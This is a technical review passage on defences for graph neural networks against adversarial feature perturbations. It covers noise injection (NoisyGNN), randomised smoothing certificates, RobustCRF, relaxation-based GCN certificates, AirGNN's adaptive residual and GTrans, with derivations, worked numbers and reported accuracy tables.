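Orthonormal weights and SepAT reduce how far an attack can move a network's output. Random noise instead makes the output vary, so that a small change in the features has little effect on how often each label comes up. NoisyGNN adds noise inside the network, while randomised smoothing adds it to the features and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. The vote makes it possible to compute a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a prediction.

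### NoisyGNN

In *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the hidden vectors passed between layers. They add it only at selected layers, because noise at every layer can ruin accuracy on new data. The method adds almost no computation, since it only requires drawing random numbers.

Their theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the network's random outputs before and after an attack. For a two-layer GCN and noise of variance β, the bound is

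γ = (‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · ε)² / (2β).

A short derivation takes three steps:

1. Suppose the features change by a Frobenius norm of at most ε. Aggregation and ReLU do not enlarge this change, and each weight matrix enlarges it by at most its norm. After two layers the change is at most ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · ε.
2. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with variance β, whose centres are a distance m apart, is m²/(2β). Inserting the distance from step 1 gives γ.
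3. No later calculation on the noisy vectors can increase the divergence, so the bound also covers the final label.

If the noise enters after the first layer, the factor ‖W⁽²⁾‖ drops out. For GIN, the norm of the adjacency matrix is an extra factor inside the bracket.

If both weight norms are 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, then γ = 0.125. By Pinsker's inequality, no label's probability changes by more than √(γ/2) = 0.25. At ε = 2 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1.

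The theorem depends on noise at prediction time, because without it β is zero and the bound is infinite. Ennadir and colleagues describe the noise as part of training in their introduction, but their theory assumes it in both training and prediction. A network trained with noise and run without it may well be more robust, but the theorem does not explain why.

Training can also weaken the noise relative to the signal. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights before the noise and halving those after it halves the relative size of the noise but otherwise leaves the network unchanged. The bound reflects this, because doubling ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ quadruples γ when the noise enters after the first layer.

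The paper also includes a proposition that average robustness guarantees worst-case robustness. It has the same flaw as the corresponding lemma for GCORN, but the bound on γ still holds for the same reason as it does there.

A single noisy prediction is random. If the correct label comes up 75% of the time, one run in four gives a wrong answer even without an attack. Taking the most common label over many runs removes most of this randomness. The limit on how much an attack can change each label's probability then becomes a guarantee about the prediction.

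### The Gaussian certificate

To label a node, randomised smoothing makes many copies of the feature matrix, adds independent noise to every entry, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Its robustness certificate requires only the share of copies that produced each label, so the method works with any GNN.

Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the leading class A and the runner-up B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the label cannot change if the perturbation has a norm below

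R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a GNN, the norm is the Frobenius norm of the changes to all features that can affect the node.

The derivation of the formula starts with an attack that adds a perturbation of norm r, which moves every noisy copy by r in the same direction. The network could behave in any way consistent with the vote shares, so the certificate has to assume the worst case.

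The attack makes copies at the back of the cloud rarer and copies at the front more common. The ratio between a copy's probability after and before the attack depends only on its position along the direction of the attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, A therefore loses the most votes if it wins exactly the copies furthest back. With a share of p_A before the attack, its region extends to a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre. The cloud then moves forward by r, and A's share falls to

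Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

B gains the most if it wins the copies furthest forward, and its share then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A remains ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.282 and −1.282, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.563 ≈ 0.64. If the attack has norm 0.5, A still gets at least Φ(0.282) ≈ 61% of the votes. At norm 0.64, this guaranteed share falls to 50%.

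In practice the vote shares come from a finite sample, so the method uses a lower bound on p_A that has a small chance of being wrong. The finite sample also limits the radius. Even if a million copies all receive the same label, the lower bound at 99% confidence is about 0.999995, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 2.2. More noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed the same, but they usually become less decisive. Networks intended for smoothing therefore usually train on noisy copies.

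A certificate guarantees that a node's predicted label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that gives every node the same label would get a certificate against any attack. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the nodes that have both a correct label and a certificate.

### Separate radii for added and deleted words

Gaussian noise suits continuous features. For binary features, flipping each entry with the same probability ruins sparse data. Flipping 10% of the entries for a Cora paper that contains 18 of the 1,433 vocabulary words would delete about two words and add about 142.

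Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, instead use two probabilities, deleting each word in a paper with probability p₋ and adding each absent word with probability p₊. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the same example paper loses about 11 words and gains about 14. Separate radii, r_d and r_a, limit how many words an attacker may delete and add.

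The simplest case has noise that only deletes words, with p₋ = 0.8. Suppose the correct label gets 90% of the votes.

- **The attacker adds r words.** The noise deletes all of them again in a share 0.8ʳ of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the clean graph. At worst, the correct label loses every other copy and keeps 0.9 × 0.8ʳ of the votes. This is 58% for two added words and 46% for three, so the certificate covers two.
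- **The attacker deletes r words.** In the clean graph, the noise already deletes those words in a share 0.8ʳ of the copies, and these are the only kind that remain after the attack. At worst, all the wrong votes were among them, and their share rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.8ʳ. This is 48% for seven deleted words and 60% for eight, so the certificate covers seven.

With 99% of the votes, the certificate would cover 17 deletions but still only three additions. No vote share could extend it to four additions, because 0.8⁴ is less than one half.

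When the noise also adds words, the copies fall into more groups. Only the r_a + r_d entries that the attacker changes matter, because the noise treats all the others identically before and after the attack. Bojchevski and colleagues group the copies by the number q of these entries that the noise flips in the clean features. Every copy in a group has the same ratio between its probabilities under the clean and the attacked features:

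η_q = [p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) · [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a).

The least favourable network gives the correct label to the groups where this ratio is highest, because the attack reduces their probability by the largest factor. The algorithm assigns the label to groups in that order until it has used up the label's vote share, then adds up their probabilities under the attacked features. If the total exceeds one half, the prediction has a certificate. A tighter version also uses the runner-up's vote share.

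There are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, whatever the size of the graph. An earlier method for equal flip probabilities needed a number of groups that grew with the square of the input size. Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML in less than 25 minutes, most of it spent running the network on a million noisy copies.

They report these average radii for a GCN:

| Noise | Deleted words | Added words |
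|---|---|---|
| Flips every entry with probability 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Hides 80% of the entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Deletes 60%, adds 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Deletes 80%, adds 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Deletes 80%, adds none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last two rows show the effect of adding a few random words. Copies of the clean graph then sometimes contain the attacker's words, so a nearly unanimous vote is also evidence of how the model classifies copies with those words. Adding random words more than doubles the radius for additions and reduces the radius for deletions by a third.

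The radii count changes anywhere in the graph, including in the target paper. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit of five words per paper would suggest if the attacker could also edit the neighbours. However, averages do not show how nodes differ or how many of the labels are correct.

### Which networks get better certificates

A smoothing certificate depends only on the vote shares, so defences that label noisy copies consistently will do well on it, whether or not they resist a carefully chosen attack on a single copy.

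This explains why the Soft Medoid and GCORN had opposite results. The Soft Medoid lowered certified robustness to feature changes at low temperatures, and only the variant closest to an unweighted average clearly raised it. Abbahaddou and colleagues plot certified accuracy on Cora against the number of added and deleted words, and GCORN scores higher than the GCN at every radius, which agrees with its higher accuracy under random noise. Their comparison covers one dataset and one baseline, and it tests a smoothed version of GCORN rather than the network attacked with PGD.

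Geisler and colleagues also tested RobustGCN, a defence that represents each node by a Gaussian distribution. This design evidently does not guarantee consistent votes. RobustGCN's accumulated score for feature changes was 4.64 on Cora-ML, compared with 5.73 for the GCN. On CiteSeer the scores were 4.27 and 4.43, too close to separate given their error ranges.

Bojchevski and colleagues found that GAT was more robust than GCN and APPNP to feature changes but less robust to edge changes. The results of Geisler and colleagues only partly agree. GAT scored 5.83 on Cora-ML, about the same as the GCN, but did worse than the GCN on CiteSeer. The advantage of GAT's learned weights may depend on the dataset or the amount of training noise.

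Ennadir and colleagues likewise report higher certified accuracy for NoisyGNN than for a GCN on Cora and CiteSeer. Their certificates cover added and deleted edges, so these results do not test the theorem about features.

### RobustCRF

*Post-hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustCRF, which averages predictions while keeping some weight on the original one. The method works with any trained network, without retraining. It uses a conditional random field, a probabilistic model in which linked variables tend to take similar values. Each variable is the prediction for one possible input graph, and two variables are linked if their graphs differ by at most a radius r.

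Let Yₐ be the network's original prediction for input a, and Ỹₐ the revised one. RobustCRF looks for revised predictions that make

s‖Ỹₐ − Yₐ‖² + (1 − s) Σ_b gₐb ‖Ỹₐ − Ỹ_b‖²

small. The first term keeps the prediction close to the original, and the second makes it similar to the predictions for nearby inputs b. The number gₐb measures how similar two inputs are, and s sets the balance between the terms. Setting the derivative with respect to Ỹₐ to zero gives the update rule

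Ỹₐ ← (sYₐ + (1 − s) Σ_b gₐb Ỹ_b) / (s + (1 − s) Σ_b gₐb).

The number of nearby inputs is infinite for continuous features, so the method draws L of them at random. The predictions for these inputs need revising too, which requires L more samples around each. After K iterations, the innermost level alone needs Lᴷ runs of the network. With L = 5 and K = 2, the settings in the paper's experiments, this is 25 runs, or 31 with the outer levels. Inference times in seconds grow accordingly:

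| Samples L | No iterations | One iteration | Two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 16.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.24 | 58.28 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 5.86 | 224.86 |

With s = 0, one iteration and every similarity equal to 1, the rule becomes a plain average of the predictions for uniformly sampled inputs. If each prediction is a single label rather than a set of probabilities, this is randomised smoothing with uniform noise. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that such smoothing does not use the original prediction and so greatly reduces clean accuracy.

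That does not always happen. Bojchevski and colleagues found that the choice of flip probabilities changed clean accuracy by at most 2%. In Geisler and colleagues' experiment, smoothing lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML only from 82.3% to 81.6%, even though the noise deleted 40% of the words. The loss of accuracy depends on the kind and amount of noise, and on whether the network was trained on it.

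On Cora, the settings chosen for RobustCRF keep its predictions close to those of the original network. With s at 0.9, five samples and similarities near 1, the original prediction has 0.9/1.4 = 64% of the weight in each update, and each sample has 7%. If an attack has reduced the probability of the correct topic to 0.4 in a two-topic problem, the samples would have to give that topic an average probability of more than 0.68 to restore the label in one iteration. On CS, where s is 0.5, the original prediction has only 17% of the weight.

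The samples are also so close to the attacked input that they carry almost no information about the clean one. On Cora the radius is 0.1, so a typical sample changes each of a node's 1,433 features by about 0.003, while the random attack in the same study uses a noise scale of 0.5. Averaging over the samples can help when the attack has pushed the input just across the boundary between two classes.

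RobustCRF provides no certificate, because the original prediction keeps a fixed weight in the result and an attack can change that prediction completely. Vote shares over random samples therefore cannot guarantee the final label, so the method's robustness has to be judged by its accuracy under attack.

### Certificates for an ordinary GCN

Smoothing certifies a vote over many predictions. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) instead provides certificates for a GCN that makes a single prediction. It assumes binary features and an attacker who can flip at most q entries per node and Q in total.

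For a target node with predicted class y*, they look for the smallest lead over a rival class y that the attacker can produce:

m = min over allowed X̃ of (score of y* − score of y).

If m is positive for every rival, no allowed attack changes the label. Computing m exactly is hard because the flips are discrete and ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann therefore solve an easier problem whose minimum cannot be higher than m.

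Their first relaxation lets features take any value between 0 and 1. The second replaces each ReLU with a region of possible outputs. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between R and S, with R negative and S positive. The relaxed output h may be any number that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ S(z − R)/(S − R).

These three lines form a triangle that contains the true ReLU. The problem becomes a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently. Zügner and Günnemann show that this program has an optimal solution in which all features are 0 or 1, so relaxing the features does not change the optimal value.

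The triangles can cost a good deal. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3, and the lead is

0.5 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z),

with two separate hidden units computing the two ReLUs. The true lead is always 0.5. At z = 0, however, the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0 and the second 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The lower bound is therefore −0.25, and the method cannot certify a prediction that no attack could change.

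A node without a certificate may therefore still be robust. The method also returns the flips that minimise the relaxed lead, which can be tested on the real network. If they change the label, the node is not robust. Nodes with neither a certificate nor a changed label remain undecided.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends these certificates to attacks in which adding a word and deleting one are weighted differently. It also notes that the relaxation is always at least as strong as interval bound propagation, a simpler method that calculates a range for each number in the network layer by layer. In the example above, each ReLU has a range from 0 to 3, so interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 3 = −2.5.

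Zügner and Günnemann could certify only a few nodes of GCNs trained in the usual way, and many nodes were provably vulnerable even to small budgets. They then trained GCNs to increase the certified lead, which raised the number of certified nodes by up to a factor of four with little effect on accuracy. Unlike SepAT, their training includes the unlabelled nodes, which matters on a dataset with as few labels as PubMed.

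Which certificate to use depends on what needs protection. The relaxation works only for GCNs and similar networks and requires their weights, but its guarantee is certain and covers the network in use. Smoothing works for any GNN, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and covers only the vote. Bojchevski and colleagues obtained comparable or better guarantees with smoothing, but noted that the comparison is not entirely fair because smoothed networks tend to be more robust to begin with.

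### When the attacker replaces all of a node's features

A certificate that covers five added words does not protect against an attacker who can rewrite whole papers. Scholten and colleagues addressed this case in 2022 with message-interception smoothing. Their method makes random copies of the graph, removing some edges and hiding the features of some nodes in each. In many copies, nothing from the attacker's nodes reaches the target node, so the prediction is the same as it would be without the attack.

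Let Δ be the share of copies in which at least one corrupted feature vector gets through. The attack can take at most this share from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ.

The condition does not depend on the size of the corruption, so the certificate covers the same kind of attack as the breakdown point. However, it guarantees that the predicted label will not change, whereas the breakdown point only guarantees that the damage is finite.

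Suppose the noise removes half the edges and hides the features of half the nodes, and the leading class has 90% of the votes against 10%. One corrupted neighbour can affect a vote only if its features are visible and its edge remains, so Δ, the probability that corrupted features reach the node being classified, is 0.25. The leading class keeps at least 65% of the votes, and the prediction is safe. With two corrupted neighbours, Δ rises to 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 and the prediction is no longer guaranteed. A corrupted node two steps away can affect a vote only if its features are visible and both edges remain, which has probability 0.125. If such nodes are connected by separate paths, the certificate covers up to three of them.

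Removing edges does not help when the target node's own features are corrupt. In this example, those features remain visible in half of the copies, so the guarantee fails. Hiding features more often, say 70% of the time, would reduce Δ to 0.3 and restore the guarantee if the vote stayed as decisive. It might stay so on a graph like Cora, where citations reveal a lot about a paper's topic.

### Poisoned features

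All the certificates so far assume fixed weights, so they cover only evasion. If the features of test nodes are present during training, as they are on Cora, an attacker who corrupts them may also change the weights, and a certificate computed for the old weights no longer applies.

Poisoning is harder to certify because the attacker's choice of features changes the trained model and therefore its predictions. In 2024, Gosch and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that training a very wide network has nearly the same outcome as fitting a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between nodes. They write the exact mathematical conditions that describe the fitted classifier, the attacker's limits and the test prediction as a single mixed-integer linear program, and use it to bound the worst prediction after training.

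The proof holds for an infinitely wide network and only approximately for a GCN with 16 hidden units. The program also grows with the number of labelled nodes and can become very slow to solve. Still, the proof provides the kind of guarantee we need if we accept Zügner and colleagues' argument against the evasion setting.

### Certified budgets and attack budgets

How certified budgets compare with those in attack experiments depends on the features. Suppose every Cora paper has four neighbours and their neighbourhoods do not overlap. A two-layer network then uses 17 papers for each prediction: the paper itself, four neighbours and 12 papers two steps away. If the features keep their raw scale, three attacks from earlier experiments make these changes within its reach:

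| Attack | Change to the 17 papers | Comparable certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Five flips on the target | 5 words | about 5 additions or 13 deletions on average |
| Closed-form attack, total norm 10 | norm 0.8 | norm 0.64 with 90% of the votes |
| Random noise of scale 0.5 | norm 78 | norm 2.2 at most |

The first two attacks are close to what smoothing can certify. The third is far beyond it, although a smoothed network may still perform well, since every vote is already taken under noise of the same scale. A Gaussian certificate has to hold for the worst direction, which random noise almost never takes. The norm of 0.64 does not cover even one flipped word, which has norm 1, so Gaussian smoothing is the wrong choice for binary features.

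The second row is still not a certificate for a total budget of 10. An attacker could use the whole budget on the 17 papers around one target, so a certificate for that target has to cover this case. The attacker cannot do the same to every paper at once, but a count of individual certificates does not take this limit into account.

In 2021, Schuchardt and colleagues introduced collective certificates, which guarantee how many labels stay unchanged when an attacker has one budget for the whole graph. Suppose 100 papers have separate neighbourhoods, and each has a certificate against two flipped words but not three. If the attacker can flip nine words across the graph, the individual certificates don't guarantee that any label stays unchanged. But changing one label takes at least three flips, so the attacker can change at most three labels, and at least 97 stay the same. Real neighbourhoods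 overlap, so one flip can affect several papers' labels. The method accounts for this by solving an optimisation problem to find how many labels the attacker could change. It improves most on individual certificates when the graph is sparse, because each flip then reaches few papers.

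## Noise experiments on residual connections and the adaptive residual

Certificates and limits on the weights mostly take a network's architecture as given, but residual connections strongly affect how corrupted features travel. A residual connection adds a node's own input vector back to the aggregated result. This allows a GNN to have many layers without making all nodes alike, but it also gives a corrupted input a direct path to the output. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, measured this effect and designed AirGNN, which gives less weight to a node's own input when it is inconsistent with the neighbours' features.

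### Noise on one node in ten

Liu and colleagues replaced the features of 10% of the nodes in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with standard normal noise. They tested three networks with and without residual connections, at depths of up to 16 layers:

- the GCN;
- GCNII, a version of the GCN for many layers that mixes the input back into each of them;
- APPNP, whose depth is the number of rounds in which it spreads its predictions along the edges.

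They measured accuracy separately on noisy and clean nodes, averaged over ten random choices of the noisy nodes. Measuring them separately matters because only a tenth of the nodes are noisy, so a gain of 27 points on those nodes raises overall accuracy by less than three points.

Without residual connections, accuracy on noisy nodes rose greatly with depth before eventually falling. Accuracy on clean nodes started to fall after two layers in the GCN and GCNII, and after ten rounds in APPNP. With residual connections, accuracy on clean nodes in GCNII and APPNP kept rising as depth increased, but accuracy on noisy nodes improved little. The GCN was an exception, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an unsuitable form of residual connection.

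### Why aggregation repairs and residuals preserve

Both effects follow from the squared penalties described earlier. Ordinary aggregation, which turns X into ÂX, is one gradient step of size 1 on the edge penalty

½ Σ over edges ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖².

Here xᵢ is node i's vector. This process, called Laplacian smoothing, quickly removes most of the noise from a node surrounded by clean ones. If every node has four neighbours and the graph has no cycles, a node's own input makes up 20% of its vector after one round and 8% after four.

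With too many rounds, the differences between classes disappear as well. All vectors in a connected graph approach multiples of a single vector, scaled by √dᵢ, and no longer contain information about the label. APPNP prevents this by mixing the input Z back in at every round:

X ← (1 − α)ÂX + αZ.

The added term comes from the squared penalty on distance to the input, and it preserves both useful differences and noise. With α = 0.1, at least 10% of a node's vector comes from its own input, however many rounds follow. If the neighbours' vectors have size 1 and noise gives the node's input size 40, the input's 10% share has size 4 and the neighbours' 90% share has size 0.9.

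A smaller α would help the noisy nodes but harm the clean ones, because all nodes share the same α.

### The AirGNN update

AirGNN replaces the squared distance to the input with the distance itself. It minimises

λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − zᵢ‖ + (1 − λ) Σ over edges ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖²,

where zᵢ holds the class scores that a small neural network computes from node i's features. The first sum is the ℓ21 norm of X − Z. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks*, who derived APPNP, GCNII and AirGNN from denoising problems of this kind, note that an unsquared penalty corresponds to assuming errors with a Laplace distribution. Compared with the Gaussian distribution that a squared penalty implies, this makes a few very large errors less surprising.

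The unsquared distance has no gradient at zero, so Liu and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which handles the two terms in turn:

1. Take a gradient step of size γ on the edge term. With γ = 1/(2(1 − λ)), the result is Y = ÂX.
2. For each node, find the xᵢ that minimises λ‖xᵢ − zᵢ‖ + ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²/(2γ).

The best xᵢ lies on the line between zᵢ and yᵢ. Let r = ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖ be the deviation, the distance between the node's input and its neighbourhood average. At a distance t from zᵢ, the cost is λt + (r − t)²/(2γ), which is lowest at t = r − γλ, or at t = 0 if r is smaller than γλ. This gives a three-step update:

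- yᵢ = Σⱼ Âᵢⱼxⱼ
- βᵢ = max(1 − γλ/‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖, 0)
- xᵢ ← (1 − βᵢ)zᵢ + βᵢyᵢ

Liu and colleagues call βᵢ the adaptive score. A high score means that the node relies on its neighbourhood, and a low score that it keeps its own input. With λ = 0.5, γ is 1 and γλ is 0.5. The last two columns show how far the node's own input moves it away from the neighbourhood average:

| Deviation | Adaptive score | Movement in AirGNN | Movement in APPNP, α = 0.1 |
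|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 25 |

In AirGNN, a node's own input moves its representation by at most γλ per round. The input has weight 1 − βᵢ = γλ/r and lies at distance r, so r cancels when the two are multiplied. An attacker who controls the node's features can choose the direction of this movement but cannot make it larger than 0.5 per round.

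The extra steps add little computation, because the amount grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of edges. The problem is convex, so the solution doesn't depend on the starting point, unlike RUNG's. Liu and colleagues prove that the updates converge to this solution, but AirGNN runs only ten rounds, so it reaches an approximation.

### Corrupted targets and corrupted neighbours

The earlier comparison of penalties used a corrupted target that starts at 10 and has four clean neighbours fixed at 0, with λ = 0.25 and no scaling by degree. The same calculation can be repeated with AirGNN's combination of penalties, and for the opposite case, where a clean target starts at 0 and one corrupted neighbour is fixed at 10. The target's correct value is 0 in both cases.

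| Penalty on edges | Penalty on own input | Corrupted target | Corrupted neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (APPNP) | Squared | 0.59 | 2.35 |
| Squared (AirGNN) | Unsquared | 0.03 | 2.47 |
| Minimax concave (RUNG) | Squared | 10 | 0 |

AirGNN limits the influence of a node's own input but not that of its neighbours, while RUNG does the reverse. Even if the corrupted target started at 1,000, AirGNN would still return 0.03 for it.

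In a real network, AirGNN would also repair the corrupted neighbour, whose value is held at 10 in this example, using that node's own neighbours. The repaired node would then pass less corruption on to clean nodes. APPNP instead mixes the corrupted neighbour's false input back in at every round.

Like RUNG, AirGNN is weak against the closed-form attack of Mafi and colleagues, because shifting every node's features in proportion to √dᵢ leaves every deviation unchanged.

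### Accuracy with noisy features

In their main tests, Liu and colleagues trained the networks and then corrupted between 1% and 30% of the nodes, chosen at random from the test set. They tuned every network on clean validation data. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, AirGNN was more accurate than GCN, GAT, GCNII and APPNP on noisy nodes, and also on clean nodes when noisy ones were present.

The most informative comparison is in the *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, which adds APPNP without its residual connection. These are the accuracies on Cora:

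| Nodes | Network | 5% noisy | 10% noisy | 20% noisy | 30% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | APPNP | 16.7% | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Noisy | APPNP, no residual | 46.9% | 44.2% | 38.1% | 35.4% |
| Noisy | AirGNN | 47.4% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 33.7% |
| Clean | APPNP | 77.3% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 53.0% |
| Clean | APPNP, no residual | 76.1% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 49.7% |
| Clean | AirGNN | 79.1% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 52.7% |
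| All | APPNP | 74.3% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| All | APPNP, no residual | 74.6% | 68.2% | 55.6% | 45.5% |
| All | AirGNN | 77.5% | 71.0% | 57.2% | 47.0% |

Standard APPNP labels noisy nodes barely better than random guessing among seven topics, which would score 14%. Removing the residual connection more than doubles its accuracy on these nodes at 5% and 10% noise. AirGNN does no better on noisy nodes than APPNP without the residual connection, but it is about 3 points more accurate on clean nodes at three of the four noise levels in the table. At high noise levels, AirGNN is no longer more accurate than standard APPNP on clean nodes.

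With no noise, AirGNN and APPNP are about equally accurate, at 83.9% and 84.2% on Cora, 72.6% and 71.9% on CiteSeer, and 80.6% and 80.4% on PubMed. AirGNN's robustness therefore comes with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data, which is unusual among the defences so far.

Label propagation scores 68.0%. AirGNN's overall accuracy is higher than that at 10% noise but drops to 64.6% at 15%. The gap between the two methods is wider on the noisy nodes, whose features contain no information. AirGNN labels at most 47.4% of these nodes correctly, so it apparently leaves much of the information in the citations unused.

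The noise percentages may also make the corruption sound more widespread than it is. The description of the experiment suggests that they are percentages of the 1,000 test papers, in which case 30% noise affects only 300 of Cora's 2,708 papers, or 11%. But the noise is extreme, with a norm many times that of a real paper's features.

### What the adaptive scores show

Liu and colleagues also averaged the adaptive scores in the last round, with noise on 10% of the nodes or with Nettack changing 80 features of each of 40 targets:

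| Dataset | Noisy nodes | Clean nodes | Nettack targets | Other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| CiteSeer | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.930 | 0.689 |
| PubMed | 0.996 | 0.869 | 0.959 | 0.826 |

Corrupted nodes have higher scores everywhere, as intended. But clean nodes on Cora also have high scores, averaging 0.924, which leaves a weight of only 0.076 for their own input. AirGNN is therefore close to APPNP without a residual connection, which probably explains why the two perform similarly on noisy nodes.

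The scores also indicate typical deviations. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, set λ to 0.5 when they ran AirGNN on Cora. With that value, a weight of 0.076 corresponds to a deviation of about 6.6, and the noisy nodes' weight of 0.002 to a deviation of about 250. Both deviations are far above the threshold of 0.5, so a node's own input moves it by 0.5 whether it is a typical clean node or a noisy one. That is a substantial correction for a clean node but almost nothing relative to the noise.

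Liu and colleagues suggest using the score to detect corrupted nodes. The average scores are encouraging, but they don't show how many clean nodes score as high as corrupted ones, which determines the number of false alarms.

### Nettack with up to 80 altered features

For the adversarial test, Liu and colleagues chose 40 test nodes at random and let Nettack change up to 80 features of each. AirGNN had the highest accuracy on the attacked nodes in all three datasets, and its lead grew as Nettack was allowed to change more features. A plain neural network that used only each node's own features was the most vulnerable, which confirms that clean neighbours help when an attacker corrupts the target.

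This setting suits AirGNN best, because the neighbours stay clean and the update limits the target's own input. The largest budget is also unrealistic for text. Cora papers contain about 18 vocabulary words each, so most of the 80 changes must be additions, which would give the altered paper several times its original number of words. Nettack chooses these words to fool a linear GCN rather than AirGNN. With only 40 targets, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

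### Heavy noise and the choice of λ

The appendix reports the same noise test on five more datasets, including CS and ogbn-arxiv. AirGNN was again the most accurate network on noisy nodes at moderate noise levels, but its accuracy dropped quickly when many nodes were noisy. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to having tuned λ on clean data, which made it unsuitable for very noisy graphs.

The limit on the residual step may explain this. Suppose a clean node averages ten equally weighted inputs, one of which is noisy and differs from the rest by 250. The first round moves the clean node by 25, and its own correct input can move it back by only 0.5. APPNP with α = 0.1 would move it back by 2.5. Later rounds dilute the error, but when many nodes are noisy, they also bring in new errors. AirGNN's rule treats any large deviation as an error in the node's own features, even when noisy neighbours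 caused it.

A higher λ might therefore work better under heavy noise. At λ = 0.9, γλ is 4.5, so a clean node with a deviation of 6.6 would keep 68% of its own input, and a noisy node with a deviation of 250 would still keep less than 2%.

When Liu and colleagues tuned λ on validation data with the same kind of feature corruption as the test data, accuracy on CS rose greatly for both noisy and clean nodes. Tuning α in APPNP the same way improved overall accuracy, but accuracy on noisy nodes remained far below that on clean nodes. The improvement requires labelled nodes with matching corruption, which is plausible for faulty sensors but less so for an attacker who picks particular targets.

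### GTrans: repairing the graph at test time

Jin and colleagues' GTrans keeps the trained network fixed and changes the corrupted graph instead. It adjusts the features by gradient descent to lower the loss, whereas a PGD attack raises it, and it does not limit how much the features may change. After every four steps on the features, it takes one step on the edges and may remove up to 5% of them.

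The labels of the test nodes are unknown, so GTrans uses two substitutes for the classification loss. The first is the loss on the labelled training nodes, whose neighbourhoods include many noisy test nodes. The second is a contrastive loss, which rewards vectors that change little when half the edges are removed at random and differ from those computed with shuffled features. With noise on 30% of the test nodes, a GCN had these accuracies on the noisy ones:

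| Dataset | No repair | Contrastive loss | Training loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 15.8% | 35.4% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| CiteSeer | 17.3% | 32.9% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| PubMed | 36.5% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 67.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 31.5% | 35.2% | 57.5% | 57.7% |

The training labels account for most of the improvement, and nearly all of it comes from changing features. On Cora, changing only the features gave 64.2%, while changing only the edges gave 15.7%, no better than leaving the graph unchanged.

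Jin and colleagues found GTrans comparable to or better than AirGNN, even when they tuned AirGNN's λ on the corrupted graph. The methods can also be combined. On Cora with 30% noise, AirGNN reached 72.7% on a graph repaired by GTrans, compared with 47.0% without repair in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A GCN with GTrans reached 67.3%, about the same as label propagation, which doesn't use the features. Of these two combinations, only the one with AirGNN clearly improves on discarding the features.

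GTrans relies on clean features and correct labels for the training nodes, so these results do not extend to poisoning. The adversarial attacks in the same study changed only edges, so the study's only evidence on corrupted features comes from tests with random noise.

### Other residual designs and their tests

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AirGNN on graphs with both corrupted features and corrupted edges, and that they do not know how it performs on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes mostly have different labels. The second gap is a serious concern because AirGNN treats disagreement with neighbours as a sign of corruption. Clean nodes in heterophilic graphs also disagree with their neighbours, so AirGNN would suppress the features they most need.

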